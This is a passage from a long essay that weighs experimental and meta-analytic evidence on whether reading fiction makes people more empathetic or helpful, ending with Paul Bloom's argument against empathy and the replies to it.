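Van Kuijk and colleagues also applied p-curve analysis to the original results. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment does nothing, and psychologists usually count a value below 0.05 as significant. When an effect is real and the experiments are large enough to detect it, most significant p-values fall well below 0.05. In Kidd and Castano's four comparisons of literary with popular fiction, the values were roughly 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, which is weak evidence that the effect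 exists. When the researchers pooled their own result with the original results and other replications, the average advantage of literary fiction was 0.79 points out of 36, which was not statistically significant.

In 2018, the Social Sciences Replication Project, led by the economist Colin Camerer, reported another failure to replicate Kidd and Castano's finding. The project repeated their comparison of literary fiction with nonfiction, using several times as many people as the original. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*, an annotated copy of Kidd and Castano's paper for students, lists it among the 21 studies the project tried to replicate. Thirteen of the 21 replicated.

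In 2019, Kidd and Castano published three preregistered replications of their own, committing to a method and analysis in advance. Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, count these among the studies in which reading fiction helped, but also list careful replications by three other teams, including Panero's, that found no effect. If a single literary story does improve performance on the eyes test, the improvement is too small or unreliable for independent researchers to reproduce consistently.

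Even a reliable improvement on the eyes test would be hard to interpret. People with larger vocabularies do better on it, because the test involves choosing between words for emotions. A reader who has just spent ten minutes on careful prose may be paying closer attention to words without understanding people any better.

### Empathy and prejudice

Other researchers have asked people to rate their own empathy. In 2013 Matthijs Bal and Martijn Veltkamp published two experiments in which Dutch students read either fiction or newspaper articles. The fiction was part of a Sherlock Holmes story in the first experiment, which had 66 students, and the opening of José Saramago's novel *Blindness* in the second, which had 97. The students rated their concern for other people before reading, immediately afterwards and a week later. They also completed a questionnaire on transportation, or how absorbed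 they had been in what they read.

Bal and Veltkamp did not find that fiction raised empathy in general. In the first experiment, students who were deeply absorbed in the Holmes story rated themselves more empathetic a week later. In both experiments, students who read fiction without becoming absorbed rated themselves less empathetic. If this is right, making a bored class read a novel could reduce the students' empathy, which would support Nussbaum's condition that reading must not be a painful duty. But the researchers did not control how absorbed students became, and those who become absorbed in a story on request may differ from the others in many ways. Both samples were also small.

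Self-ratings also have a more basic problem. A student who has just been moved by a story may call herself caring because she feels that way at the moment, or because she guesses that the researchers hope for that answer.

The psychologist Dan Johnson and his colleagues studied prejudice using an extract from Shaila Abdullah's novel *Saffron Dreams*, in which men attack a Muslim woman on the New York subway. Some participants read the extract, while others read a summary of the same events without the dialogue and inner thoughts. This is a good comparison because both groups learn the same facts, so any difference must come from how the story is told. Johnson's team reported that readers of the full extract showed less prejudice against Arab Muslims and, in a second article, that they were less inclined to sort racially ambiguous faces into sharply separate groups.

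Johnson used more than questionnaires. In one task, described in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024), participants completed word fragments that could become either neutral words or positive or negative ones. People are less likely to see through this kind of task than a direct question about Muslims. But participants did it soon after reading, and each experiment had only about a hundred participants or fewer.

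In Italy, Loris Vezzali and his colleagues worked with a primary school class of 34 children over six weeks. Some read and discussed passages about prejudice from the *Harry Potter* books, such as the scene in which a pure-blood wizard insults Hermione for having non-magical parents. Others read neutral passages from the same books. Children who identified with Harry and had read about prejudice came to think better of immigrants. The sample was small, however, and the discussions may have mattered more than the passages. Wojciech Małecki and his colleagues studied about 900 Polish readers and found that people who had read about the abuse of an animal in a passage from a novel cared more about animal welfare than people who had read another text.

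These results suggest that a story can shift attitudes towards the group it portrays, at least briefly. But the researchers chose stories that would improve readers' attitudes. Wimmer and colleagues report an argument by Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend that such experiments do not rule out that fiction also increases prejudice. Readers might well become more prejudiced if Johnson's experiment were run with a chapter of *The Clansman*.

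The philosophers and psychologists who work with Currie have run their own experiments, mostly with negative results. In two experiments published in 2021, with 258 and 262 readers, people read versions of the same short story that varied in whether it was told in the first or third person and whether it revealed the main character's thoughts. The narrative technique made almost no difference to readers' social or moral cognition. The group later tried measures that are harder to fake. They tracked people's pupils and gaze during a sad video, asked them to interpret the movements of animated triangles, and timed how quickly they associated concepts with morality. They again found no benefit from reading fiction.

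### Dropped pens and donations

In 2012, Johnson published the most cited experiment on helping. Students read a short story he had written to arouse compassion, and reported how absorbed they had been and how much they had felt for the characters. An experimenter then dropped some pens, as if by accident. Students who had been more absorbed in the story were more likely to help pick them up.

Picking up pens is conduct, if only a minor kind, and the students did not know that anyone was measuring it. But every student read the story, so the experiment had no comparison group and cannot show that the story made anyone more helpful. A friendly, cooperative student might put more effort into reading the story because the experimenter asked her to, and might pick up the pens out of the same wish to help.

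In 2013, Johnson and colleagues asked some readers, chosen at random, to form vivid mental images of a story as they read. These readers felt more empathy and were more likely to help afterwards than the others. Because the selection was random, the readers' personalities cannot easily explain the difference. The experiment gives some evidence that the way people read a story affects what they do next, but it does not show whether they would have been less helpful if they had read nothing.

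In a 2015 study, the literary scholar Emy Koopman gave about two hundred people texts on depression and grief. Some read informative articles, some true accounts of a person's life, and some literary stories. She then gave them the chance to donate to a related charity. Dodell-Feder and colleagues list her study with Johnson's as evidence that fiction increases helpful behaviour. Donating to a charity for depressed people is much closer to what Nussbaum hopes for than picking up pens is. However, the request came from the researcher, directly after the reading, when the subject was still fresh.

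The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May compared stories with arguments in four online experiments published in 2022. Participants read a philosophical argument for giving to charity, a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations, both, or a control text such as a passage from a physics textbook. In three of the experiments, participants had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and had to say in advance how much of it they would give away. Those who had read the story, with or without the argument, gave about a dollar more on average than the control group. The argument on its own had a weaker and less consistent effect.

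This is a large effect for a text that takes a few minutes to read, and the researchers replicated it. But the story was about a child whom charity had helped, and the researchers invited readers to give to charity immediately afterwards, so the experiment was much like a fundraising letter. *Middlemarch* is not about a particular charity, and its readers are not asked for a donation when they finish it.

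### The average of the experiments

When experiments disagree, researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages their effect sizes and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, combined 53 effects from 14 studies, some of them unpublished. They found that people who read fiction did better on measures of social cognition than people who read nonfiction or nothing, with an average effect size of 0.15 to 0.16. They searched for studies of helpful behaviour as well as empathy and theory of mind, but the only measure of helpful behaviour among the 53 effects was Koopman's, which used donations.

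Wimmer and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2024. Currie is a co-author, so the team is unlikely to be biased in fiction's favour. They combined 371 effects from 70 experiments, with about 11,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.14. The results were statistically significant only for empathy, at 0.16, and theory of mind, at 0.15.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.15 means that about 56 per cent of the people who read fiction score above the average person who did not. On the eyes test, this effect would be about two-thirds of one question out of 36, which is too small for a teacher to notice in her class or a reader to notice in himself.

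The average also depends on what the comparison group did. Fiction readers were ahead of people who read nothing by 0.23, but ahead of people who read nonfiction by only 0.10. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading anything at all, perhaps because it settles people down before a test, so only the smaller figure supports a case for novels in particular.

Even that estimate may be too high. The average effect was 0.18 in published experiments but 0.04 in unpublished ones, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and other checks found less evidence of bias. Wimmer and colleagues found no sign that researchers had manipulated their analyses to get significant results. They think it more likely that researchers leave experiments with disappointing results unpublished.

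Selective publication is a serious worry because the experiments were small. The typical one had about 50 people in each group, so a difference had to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant, nearly three times the average that the meta-analysis found. If the true effect is 0.14, an experiment of that size has only an 11 per cent chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate will be too large. A journal that prints mainly significant results will therefore give its readers an inflated idea of what fiction does. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, researchers would need about 800 people in each group.

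Low numbers also mean that failures to find an effect prove little. For moral cognition, which covers moral judgment and how much people care about being moral, the average effect was 0.08, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.18. The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as the effect on empathy.

Only about a fifth of the effects in the meta-analysis by Wimmer and her colleagues concerned anything undesirable, such as prejudice. Researchers have mostly looked for benefits, so we know much less about harm. The meta-analysis also included only measures of cognition, so its average effect is not direct evidence of how readers behave.

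### From empathy to helping

We can still make a rough estimate of how much a small gain in empathy would affect helping. Suppose that reading a story raises empathy by 0.15 standard deviations, as the meta-analyses suggest. Next we need to know how strongly empathy influences helping. Assume, purely for illustration, that a person who becomes one standard deviation more empathetic becomes 0.2 standard deviations more inclined to help. The effect of the story on helping is then

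0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 standard deviations.

If half of the people who have not read the story would stop to pick up a stranger's pens, a shift of 0.03 would raise the share to about 51.2 per cent among those who have read it. That is roughly one extra helper for every 80 readers.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 27,000 people in each group, more than twice as many as took part in all 70 experiments combined. If we double the assumed influence of empathy to 0.4, the effect of the story rises to 0.06, or about one extra helper for every 40 readers. An experiment would still need nearly 7,000 people in each group to detect it.

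The calculation assumes that the story affects helping only by raising empathy. Some stories also inform readers or make them think of a particular charity, which might have much larger effects. This may be why the readers of Schwitzgebel's story gave so much more. On the other hand, the calculation may overstate the effect of empathy, because it assumes that the gain is real and lasts until the reader meets somebody who needs help.

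If reading makes people more helpful only by increasing their empathy, an experiment that tests whether a hundred students help pick up dropped pens should almost never find that a story makes them noticeably more helpful. When one does, either the story worked in some other way, the students who helped were different to begin with, or the result was due to chance.

A tiny effect can still matter if enough people read the book. If one extra person in every 80 readers helps someone, a million readers would include 12,500 extra helpers. That is a reason to persuade large numbers of people to read, but it gives any one reader little reason to expect that a novel will make them kinder.

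### Years of reading

Nussbaum and Booth had in mind people who read seriously for years, not people who spend ten minutes with a short story. To study such readers, psychologists usually use the Author Recognition Test, in which participants tick the authors they recognise on a list of names. In the version that van Kuijk and her colleagues used, half of the 130 names were invented, and participants lost a point for each invented name they ticked. The test works better than asking people how much they read, because many would exaggerate.

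Wimmer and colleagues also combined 114 studies of lifetime reading, with about 30,000 participants. The average correlation between reading fiction and the various abilities was 0.16, where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The table shows the correlations beside the results of the experiments.

| Outcome | Effect size in experiments | Correlation with lifetime fiction reading |
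|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Theory of mind | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Judgments about other groups | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 |
| Moral cognition | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Knowledge | 0.11 (not significant) | not analysed |
| General cognitive abilities | not analysed | 0.26 |
| Verbal abilities | not analysed | 0.43 |

In this meta-analysis, people who have read a lot of fiction score slightly higher on empathy and theory of mind. But like Currie's friend who reads Proust, they may have had these qualities before they started reading novels. Upbringing or education could also raise both reading and test scores, and the correlations are not adjusted for such causes.

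Scores on the eyes test also correlate strongly with verbal ability. People who are good with words tend to read more, and they do better on the test because they know the words it uses. A study could therefore find that readers are better at recognising emotions even if they understand other people no better than anyone else does.

Raymond Mar and his colleagues still found a link between reading fiction and empathy after allowing for differences in personality. Dodell-Feder and colleagues cite research that followed people over time and found that children who read for pleasure, and adults who read fiction, later behaved more helpfully. This research is valuable because it measures behaviour and the reading came first. But children who like books may already be gentler than their classmates or have more attentive parents, and either could explain why they are more helpful later.

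Experiments avoid this problem, but having people read one short text is a poor test of what years of reading do. Most of the texts in Wimmer's meta-analysis were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, a chapter at most. Currie and colleagues say that a large and lasting change from a single episode of reading would be surprising. They think the lack of strong evidence should not discourage longer studies.

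Even when scores rise a few minutes after people read a short story, the cause may only be priming. A story about people gets readers thinking about thoughts and feelings, which temporarily improves their performance on tasks that involve thoughts and feelings. If readers were improving through practice, longer texts should produce larger effects. The meta-analysis did not find this, but the range of lengths was too narrow to rule out improvement through practice.

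Dodell-Feder and colleagues ran the most serious attempt at a longer experiment. They randomly assigned young adults to read fiction, to read nonfiction about subjects such as natural science, or to do no reading for pleasure. The first two groups read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or about 15 hours. They could choose from a large number of texts, so their reading was more like ordinary reading than in most experiments. Afterwards the researchers measured theory of mind, empathy and social functioning, including loneliness and the number of people each participant saw regularly.

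The fiction readers did no better than either of the other groups on any of the three measures. The only significant difference was that the nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than the people who had not read for pleasure. Since the nonfiction was not about people, it is hard to see why it would make them more empathetic, and the difference may be due to chance. Unlike most researchers, the team also found no link between lifetime reading and social abilities.

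The researchers enrolled 287 people in the trial, but 57 dropped out and technical problems left complete results for only 210. With 70 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations about one time in seven, and an effect of 0.5 more than four times in five. The trial is therefore good evidence that 15 hours of fiction does not change people greatly, but it could easily have missed a small effect. It also lasted only four weeks, so it did not test the effects of reading over a lifetime.

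The researchers had also planned to measure helping by dropping pencils in front of the participants, but they lacked data for 36 per cent of participants and left the measure out of their analysis. The best trial of sustained reading therefore has no result about conduct.

### How Keen's and Currie's doubts fare

Keen wrote that nobody had yet proved a link between novel reading, narrative empathy and altruism, and that is still true. The results on helping come from a few small experiments, and in the most convincing one the story was almost an appeal for money. That result is consistent with her view that characters ask nothing of readers, because the researchers made the request.

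But evidence is scarce mostly because researchers have rarely looked for it. In the experiments that measured helping, readers who were more involved in a story tended to help more. Keen objected that people applied Batson's findings about real sufferers to fiction without testing whether they hold there. Johnson's experiment with mental images is a first step toward that test. His readers had no way to help the characters, and nothing in the story encouraged them to pick up after an experimenter, yet those who pictured the story vividly were more helpful. If a large, preregistered experiment confirmed this, Keen would have to accept that empathy for characters can lead readers to help people who have nothing to do with the story.

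Currie's demand for evidence looks wise after what happened with the eyes test. Many people accepted Kidd and Castano's result because they wanted it to be true, and independent researchers then struggled to reproduce it. Currie was also right to distrust tests taken minutes after reading.

The averages fit less well with Dubourg and Baumard's more extreme skepticism about whether fiction affects beliefs at all. The experiments' average effect on knowledge was 0.11, with a margin of error from -0.10 to 0.32. That is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect twice as large as the one on empathy. Johnson's and Małecki's results suggest that stories can change at least some attitudes. We do not know how much readers learn, so the claim that they learn nothing is not justified by this evidence.

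The experiments on helping also don't support Currie's suggestion about moral self-licensing, that readers who have wept over a character may feel they have done their share. If this were common, the students who felt most for Johnson's characters should have been less likely than the others to pick up the pens from the floor, but they were the most likely to do so.

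## Whether empathy is a good guide to action: Bloom's case

Even if a large experiment showed that people who feel for characters go on to help others, they might help the wrong people, or help one person at the expense of several. In his Boston Review essay *Against Empathy* (2014), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that empathy often misdirects people in these ways. He expanded the essay into a book with the same title in 2016.

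### What Bloom is against

In the book version of *Against Empathy*, Bloom defines empathy as "coming to experience the world as you think someone else does". He means affective empathy, which Adam Smith and other eighteenth-century philosophers called sympathy. He is not attacking kindness, love, morality or cognitive empathy, though he agrees with Posner that cognitive empathy is amoral. He favours compassion, and thinks we can have it without affective empathy. In an example that the Garrison Institute quotes, he can comfort a child who is afraid of a thunderstorm without feeling any fear himself.

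Some reviewers think this narrow definition makes Bloom's case too easy to argue. The theologian Stephen Pope doubts that anyone believes feeling what others feel is absolutely necessary for moral goodness, let alone sufficient. Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017) complains that publishers reward counterintuitive titles and that Bloom isn't really against empathy. The complaint about the title is fair, but some prominent people do hold views close to the one he attacks. In his Carnegie Council book talk, *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom cites the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who explains evil as the erosion of empathy, and Barack Obama, who called a lack of empathy the biggest deficit in America and the world.

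Bloom's argument works less well against Nussbaum, who agrees that empathy is not enough to make people act well, than against people who think novels do good simply by making readers feel more for others.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. We feel affective empathy for particular people whom we can picture.
2. We feel it more readily for people who are near, familiar or like us.
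3. It does not grow in proportion to the number of people who need help.
4. It can make us want to hurt whoever has harmed the people we feel for.
5. Compassion can move us to help without these faults, or with much less of them.
6. So compassion, guided by reasoning about what will do most good, is a better guide to action.

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one spot brightly and leaves everything else dark. His simplest example is a vaccine that makes one girl fatally ill but saves many other children. People can imagine her parents' grief and may demand that the government stop the vaccinations. They can't feel anything comparable for the parents of the children the vaccine saves, because nobody knows which children those are.

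To support the second premise, Bloom cites an experiment by Grit Hein and colleagues in which male football fans watched another man receive electric shocks while a scanner recorded their brain activity. When the man supported their own team, areas involved in feeling pain became active. When he supported a rival team, those areas responded less, and areas associated with pleasure became active. The experiment had fewer than twenty participants, but it fits the common observation that people react more strongly to a death in their own town than to a hundred deaths abroad.

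Bloom's evidence on aggression comes partly from work with his student Nick Stagnaro, which he describes in an interview with Kirkpatrick (2016). They told people about an invented atrocity in which journalists or other victims were kidnapped and tortured, then gave them a range of possible American responses, from doing nothing to a ground invasion. People who scored higher on a standard empathy test wanted harsher retaliation. This is only a correlation, and empathetic people may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on war.

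Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin reported a better-controlled result in 2014. Their participants read about a student who was short of money, then decided how much painfully hot sauce her rival in a contest, who had done nothing wrong, would have to eat. They chose a larger amount if they had read that the student was distressed about her finances than if she seemed untroubled.

It is harder to tell whether empathy is to blame in real political events. Bloom discusses Willie Horton, a prisoner who raped a woman while on temporary release under a Massachusetts programme. The state ended the programme, although some analyses suggested that it had reduced crime overall, and Republicans used the case against Governor Michael Dukakis in the 1988 presidential election. Bloom blames empathy with Horton's victims. Swanson, in *the limits of empathy*, objects that the famous television advertisement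 showed Horton but told viewers nothing about the victims as people, so viewers may have felt fear and racial hatred instead. Swanson's explanation of the advertisement is more plausible than Bloom's. The example still shows that one crime can outweigh statistics in politics, but not that empathy is the cause.

### Moving a sick child up the list

Bloom's best evidence that empathy itself causes unfairness is an experiment involving a waiting list. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson et al. played students an interview with Sheri Summers, a girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that could not save her but would make the rest of her life more comfortable. Other children were ahead of her on the list because they had waited longer or needed the treatment more.

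The researchers asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. They then offered each student the chance to move her into the group that would get help immediately, which meant passing over children above her. Of the students who listened objectively, 33 per cent moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those who imagined her feelings. There were only about 30 students in each group, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 40 points, but the observed difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

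In the article's other experiment, students divided benefits and burdens between strangers. Those who favoured the person they felt empathy for agreed with the other students that doing so was less fair and less moral. Empathy had led them to act against a standard of fairness they still held.

The students who moved Sheri up had listened to one person's story and imagined it from her point of view, as novelists ask readers to do. They never heard from the children ahead of her. If they had listened to all of those children too, they might not have moved her.

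### One child or eight

Most of the evidence that people neglect numbers comes from research on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one named sufferer than to many described by statistics. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give to save either one sick child or eight. In every version, a new drug would save the one child, or all eight, if people raised 1.5 million shekels (then about $300,000). Some versions gave no details about the children, while others gave their age, their age and names, or their age, names and a photograph.

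On average, students offered 84 shekels for one child shown with a name and photograph, but 43 for eight children shown the same way. Students who knew nothing about the children offered 47 for one and 44 for eight. A name and photograph raised offers for one child but not for a group, and the number of children made no significant difference overall. Some of the variation was probably chance, because students who knew only a single child's age offered 26 shekels, less than students who knew nothing.

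In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars each to complete an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. People whose letter showed a picture and description of a little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those whose letter contained statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

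Half of the participants first read a short explanation of the identifiable victim effect. Among them, the average gift to the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. This is awkward for Bloom, because people who learned about the bias became fairer only by giving less to the girl, and the other hungry children gained nothing. Small and her colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so we can't say whether people normally give the girl too much or the others too little.

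A fixed sum makes the difference between empathy and reasoned compassion easier to see. Suppose a charity has the 1.5 million shekels in Kogut and Ritov's story. It can treat either Noa, a two-year-old whose photograph is on the director's desk, or eight other two-year-olds whose names the director doesn't know. All nine will die without treatment and recover with it. If the director imagines Noa's fear and pays for her treatment, eight children die instead of one.

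A director guided by reasoned compassion would also consider how well the treatment works, so she would not always choose the larger group. If it would cure Noa nine times in ten but each of the eight others only one time in ten, she should treat Noa, because she could expect to save 0.9 of a life that way and 0.8 by treating the eight.

Suppose the charity has to raise the money from 20,000 people who give as Kogut and Ritov's students did. An appeal with Noa's name and photograph raises about 1.68 million shekels, and she gets her treatment. An appeal for eight unnamed children raises about 880,000, which is not enough, and all eight die. On average, each donor has offered 84 shekels for Noa and about 5.5 for each of the other children, so donors seem to value her about 15 times as much as each of the others.

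But each of these donors saw only one appeal and may have given what he could spare, so none of them chose Noa over eight children. In another article published in 2005, Kogut and Ritov let people see both appeals and choose between them, and these people tended to prefer the group. At least part of the bias therefore depends on seeing one appeal at a time.

### What the later studies leave of Bloom's case

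The identifiable victim effect is much weaker than the early experiments suggest. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and getting help for that victim. That is an effect size of about 0.10, compared with nearly 0.9 for the difference between the girl and the statistics in Small's first experiment. The average was higher in narrower circumstances, especially when the appeal showed a photograph of one poor child who was not responsible for her situation.

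Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the studies in that meta-analysis and concluded that selective publication had probably inflated the average. They also repeated two of Small's experiments with about a thousand people online and found no identifiable victim effect. Their margin of error extends to an effect size of about 0.11, so the result is compatible with Lee and Feeley's average but not with an effect near 0.9. One weakness is that the donations were hypothetical, and people may be less careful with imaginary money.

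In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people would give more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. Bloom therefore can't rely on a general rule that a name and a face greatly increase giving, although a photograph of one poor child may still increase it a little.

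There is also evidence, independent of names and faces, that people neglect numbers. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. But it isn't clear that empathy explains these answers. Someone who feels nothing for any particular bird may still not know how to put a dollar value on saving 200,000.

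The same doubt applies to donations. In Small's first experiment, people who saw the girl's picture gave more than twice as much as people who read the statistics, but they did not report significantly stronger feelings. So the later studies weaken Bloom's third premise less than they weaken the identifiable victim effect, though neither set of studies shows that empathy is the cause. The experiment with Sheri Summers is better evidence against empathy because the researchers varied whether students imagined her feelings.

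### Whether compassion does better

Bloom needs an alternative to empathy that still gets people to act, and he agrees with David Hume that reason alone cannot do this. He found compassion through Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who worked with the neuroscientist Tania Singer. Singer's group trained people first to share the suffering of others and then to wish them well with warmth. The empathy training made people feel worse when they watched distressing films, and the compassion training then made them feel better. Bloom infers that compassion gives people energy to help, while affective empathy wears them out, which is a serious problem for nurses and therapists.

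Bloom also has evidence about people without such training. In several studies published in 2016, he, Jillian Jordan and Dorsa Amir asked people how far they shared others' feelings and, separately, how much they cared about others' welfare. People who cared more acted more generously, but those who shared others' feelings more did not, and were sometimes less generous. These findings are correlations, but they support Bloom's claim that the two tendencies are different.

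However, Bloom's best evidence against empathy may also be evidence against compassion. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson defines the emotion he studies as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need", and his examples include compassion and tenderness. By that definition, the students who moved Sheri up the list may have acted from compassion. The full title of the 1995 article mentions a conflict between compassion and justice. Batson asked the students to imagine Sheri's feelings, so they probably felt both compassion and empathy in Bloom's sense, and the experiment can't show which one made them unfair.

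Lupoli et al. (2017) found that compassion can also compromise honesty. They asked participants to give feedback on a badly written essay, and those they had led to feel compassion for its writer were more likely to tell kind lies. Such lies may be harmless, but they can leave a student unaware of what she needs to improve.

At a 2018 conference, an audience member asked Bloom whether compassion has the same faults as empathy. He answered that it does, but to a lesser extent. That is plausible, because we can feel compassion for people in general, including people who are not yet born. But compassion for Noa could still lead the director to neglect the eight. To choose well she has to count the children, so she must rely heavily on the reasoning in "rational compassion".

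Bloom prefers rules that keep biasing information away from the person who decides, because he doesn't expect people to correct their biases by trying harder. His example is orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen. He thinks screens removed the bias against women, though the evidence for such a large effect is disputed. According to Decolonizing Solidarity (2020), he also takes up the critic Elaine Scarry's suggestion that we give less weight to our own lives, since we can't imagine a crowd of strangers as vividly as ourselves. A hospital could apply the idea by hiding patients' names from whoever manages the waiting list.

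Bloom allows some favouritism. Prospect's *Against Empathy* reports that he finds complete impartiality neither plausible nor admirable, and doesn't object to parents who pay for a better school for their own child. His argument mainly concerns decisions about strangers, where it is hard to defend saving one child instead of eight just because we have seen her photograph.

### Bloom on fiction

Bloom enjoys fiction and thinks empathy accounts for much of the pleasure, but he doubts that fiction does readers much moral good. In a response to an essay on empathy, he calls himself "a fiction skeptic". Like Currie, he thinks readers overestimate how well they have understood other minds. He cites research by Nicholas Epley and his colleagues showing that people are confident about what others think but are often wrong. He writes that novels can give us some idea of what it's like to be an autistic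 teenager, but much less than we hope. He still accepts that "the right fiction" might help certain moral qualities flourish.

Bloom's more distinctive objection is that stories can rouse empathy for bad causes. At a Modern Language Association panel in January 2018, he called both *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Birth of a Nation* powerful empathic works, according to an attendee's notes in *But Does Fiction Make Us Better?* (Aqueduct Press, 2018).

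Bloom knows that Nussbaum would tell teachers to choose the right works or teach all works in the right way. He replied at the panel that people more powerful than literature professors are spreading their own stories. His example was Donald Trump, who repeatedly told crowds about Kate Steinle, a woman shot dead in San Francisco by a man who was in the country illegally. Her death was real, but listeners learned nothing from it about how often immigrants commit murder.

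Bloom's reply refutes the idea that a story must be morally good because it makes people feel for someone who suffers. It doesn't show that literature professors should stop choosing good books. If demagogues tell misleading stories, others have more reason to tell better ones.

### An argument against novels

Bloom does not develop a full case against novels from his criticism of empathy, but we can construct one:

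1. A novel usually follows a few individuals in great detail and says little about everyone else affected by what happens.
2. Readers feel most for the people whom they can picture most vividly.
3. If reading is practice, as Nussbaum holds, then people who read many novels practise responding in this way.
4. The habit carries over into life, where the people we can picture are often not the ones who most need help.
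5. So reading novels strengthens the bias that Bloom describes.

Nussbaum's own example from *Hard Times* shows how this might happen. Sissy Jupe is right that a low percentage of deaths at sea is no comfort to the bereaved. But if a new safety rule reduces the deaths from 500 to 400, nobody can write about the hundred sailors it saved, because nobody knows who they are. A reader who has learned from Sissy to distrust percentages may undervalue the rule.

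The third and fourth premises are the weakest. They assume that reading changes people's habits, which Keen and Currie doubt, and the experiments suggest that reading has a small average effect on empathy. A skeptic can't consistently say that novels are too weak to make readers kinder but strong enough to make them noticeably more biased. The argument is a bigger problem for Nussbaum, Booth and others who believe novels shape their readers, because they have to explain why readers would acquire the sympathy but not the bias.

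### Turning attention to outsiders

One explanation is that novels can correct a bias by making readers picture people they usually ignore. If a reader cares a great deal about her neighbours and hardly at all about refugees, a novel that makes her care more about refugees makes her more impartial. Patrick Colm Hogan, who spoke on the same panel as Bloom, thinks there is some evidence that stories can teach readers to see a particular group as human, but much less that literature trains empathy in general. The experiments on prejudice give limited support to the claim about particular groups.

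This reply works when the book is well chosen and the reader starts with the prejudice it addresses. But a novel about one refugee family leaves refugees from other countries as invisible as before. Someone also has to decide which outsiders deserve a novel, and they need a better guide than empathy to make that choice.

### Widening empathy

Hogan also distinguishes spontaneous empathy from cultivated empathy. He accepts that our spontaneous feelings are biased, but says ethicists recommend the cultivated kind, which we deliberately extend to everyone affected by a decision. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, similarly argues that empathy is a virtue people can develop, and that critics wrongly treat it as a fixed trait. Bloom himself writes that people can direct empathy "by acts of will".

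In experiments in 2011, the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed participants either one child from Darfur or eight. Participants felt less for the eight only when they expected to be asked for a donation. Cameron and Payne concluded that people hold back their feelings for a large group because helping it might be overwhelming or expensive. If so, people can feel for many sufferers at once but often avoid doing so.

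That makes novels look more promising, because readers of a novel don't expect to be asked for anything. On Cameron and Payne's account, the freedom from obligation that worries Keen may let readers feel for a whole city after an earthquake, whereas a charity appeal about the same earthquake would make them shut off their feelings. But the feelings they have while reading may not last once they receive another appeal.

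The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues more generally that people choose when to empathise and can choose differently. In experiments he published with Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck in 2014, people who believed that empathy can grow tried harder to empathise when it was difficult, for instance by listening longer to someone of another race. People also seem to approve of fairer empathy. In two studies by Zoë Fowler, Kyle Fiore Law and Brendan Gaesser, 604 participants rated characters who felt equally for strangers and those close to them as more moral than characters who felt more for either group.

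These findings show that people can adjust their empathy somewhat and admire those who spread it evenly, but not that anyone can spread it evenly over eight children, let alone a million. Bloom compares such efforts to trying hard not to be racist, which he says doesn't work very well. A charity director who tries to feel equally for all nine children will probably do worse than one who counts them.

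### Whether compassion needs empathy first

Defenders of empathy also argue that people would never develop compassion without it. Hogan says we necessarily pass through empathy on the way to sympathy. If he is right, Bloom can't recommend compassion while rejecting empathy, and a novel that makes readers share someone's feelings may start a process that ends in reasoned concern. But in Boston Review, Bloom called the idea that empathy and compassion come as a package "almost surely mistaken". He says toddlers in studies at his laboratory show kindness and concern before they show much affective empathy.

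Bloom's example of a child frightened by a thunderstorm shows that we can comfort someone without sharing their fear at that moment. But the adult who comforts the child has been afraid before, and perhaps could not otherwise have understood why the child needed comforting. So Bloom has a good case that we don't need empathy each time we help someone, but his case that we never needed it is weaker.

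This leaves a possible role for novels. A healthy reader who has never thought much about chronic pain might share a character's exhaustion for an afternoon, and afterwards take the subject seriously even when it stirs no feeling. Leslie Jamison, who wrote the essay collection *The Empathy Exams*, replied to Bloom in a similar way, saying that empathy does not automatically make us better but "can make us better" (quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine, 2014). Bloom could accept that, since he calls empathy a possible "moral spark" in his interview with Kirkpatrick. But he adds that racism can also be a spark, as when a politician uses it to win support for a just war.

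### Many viewpoints

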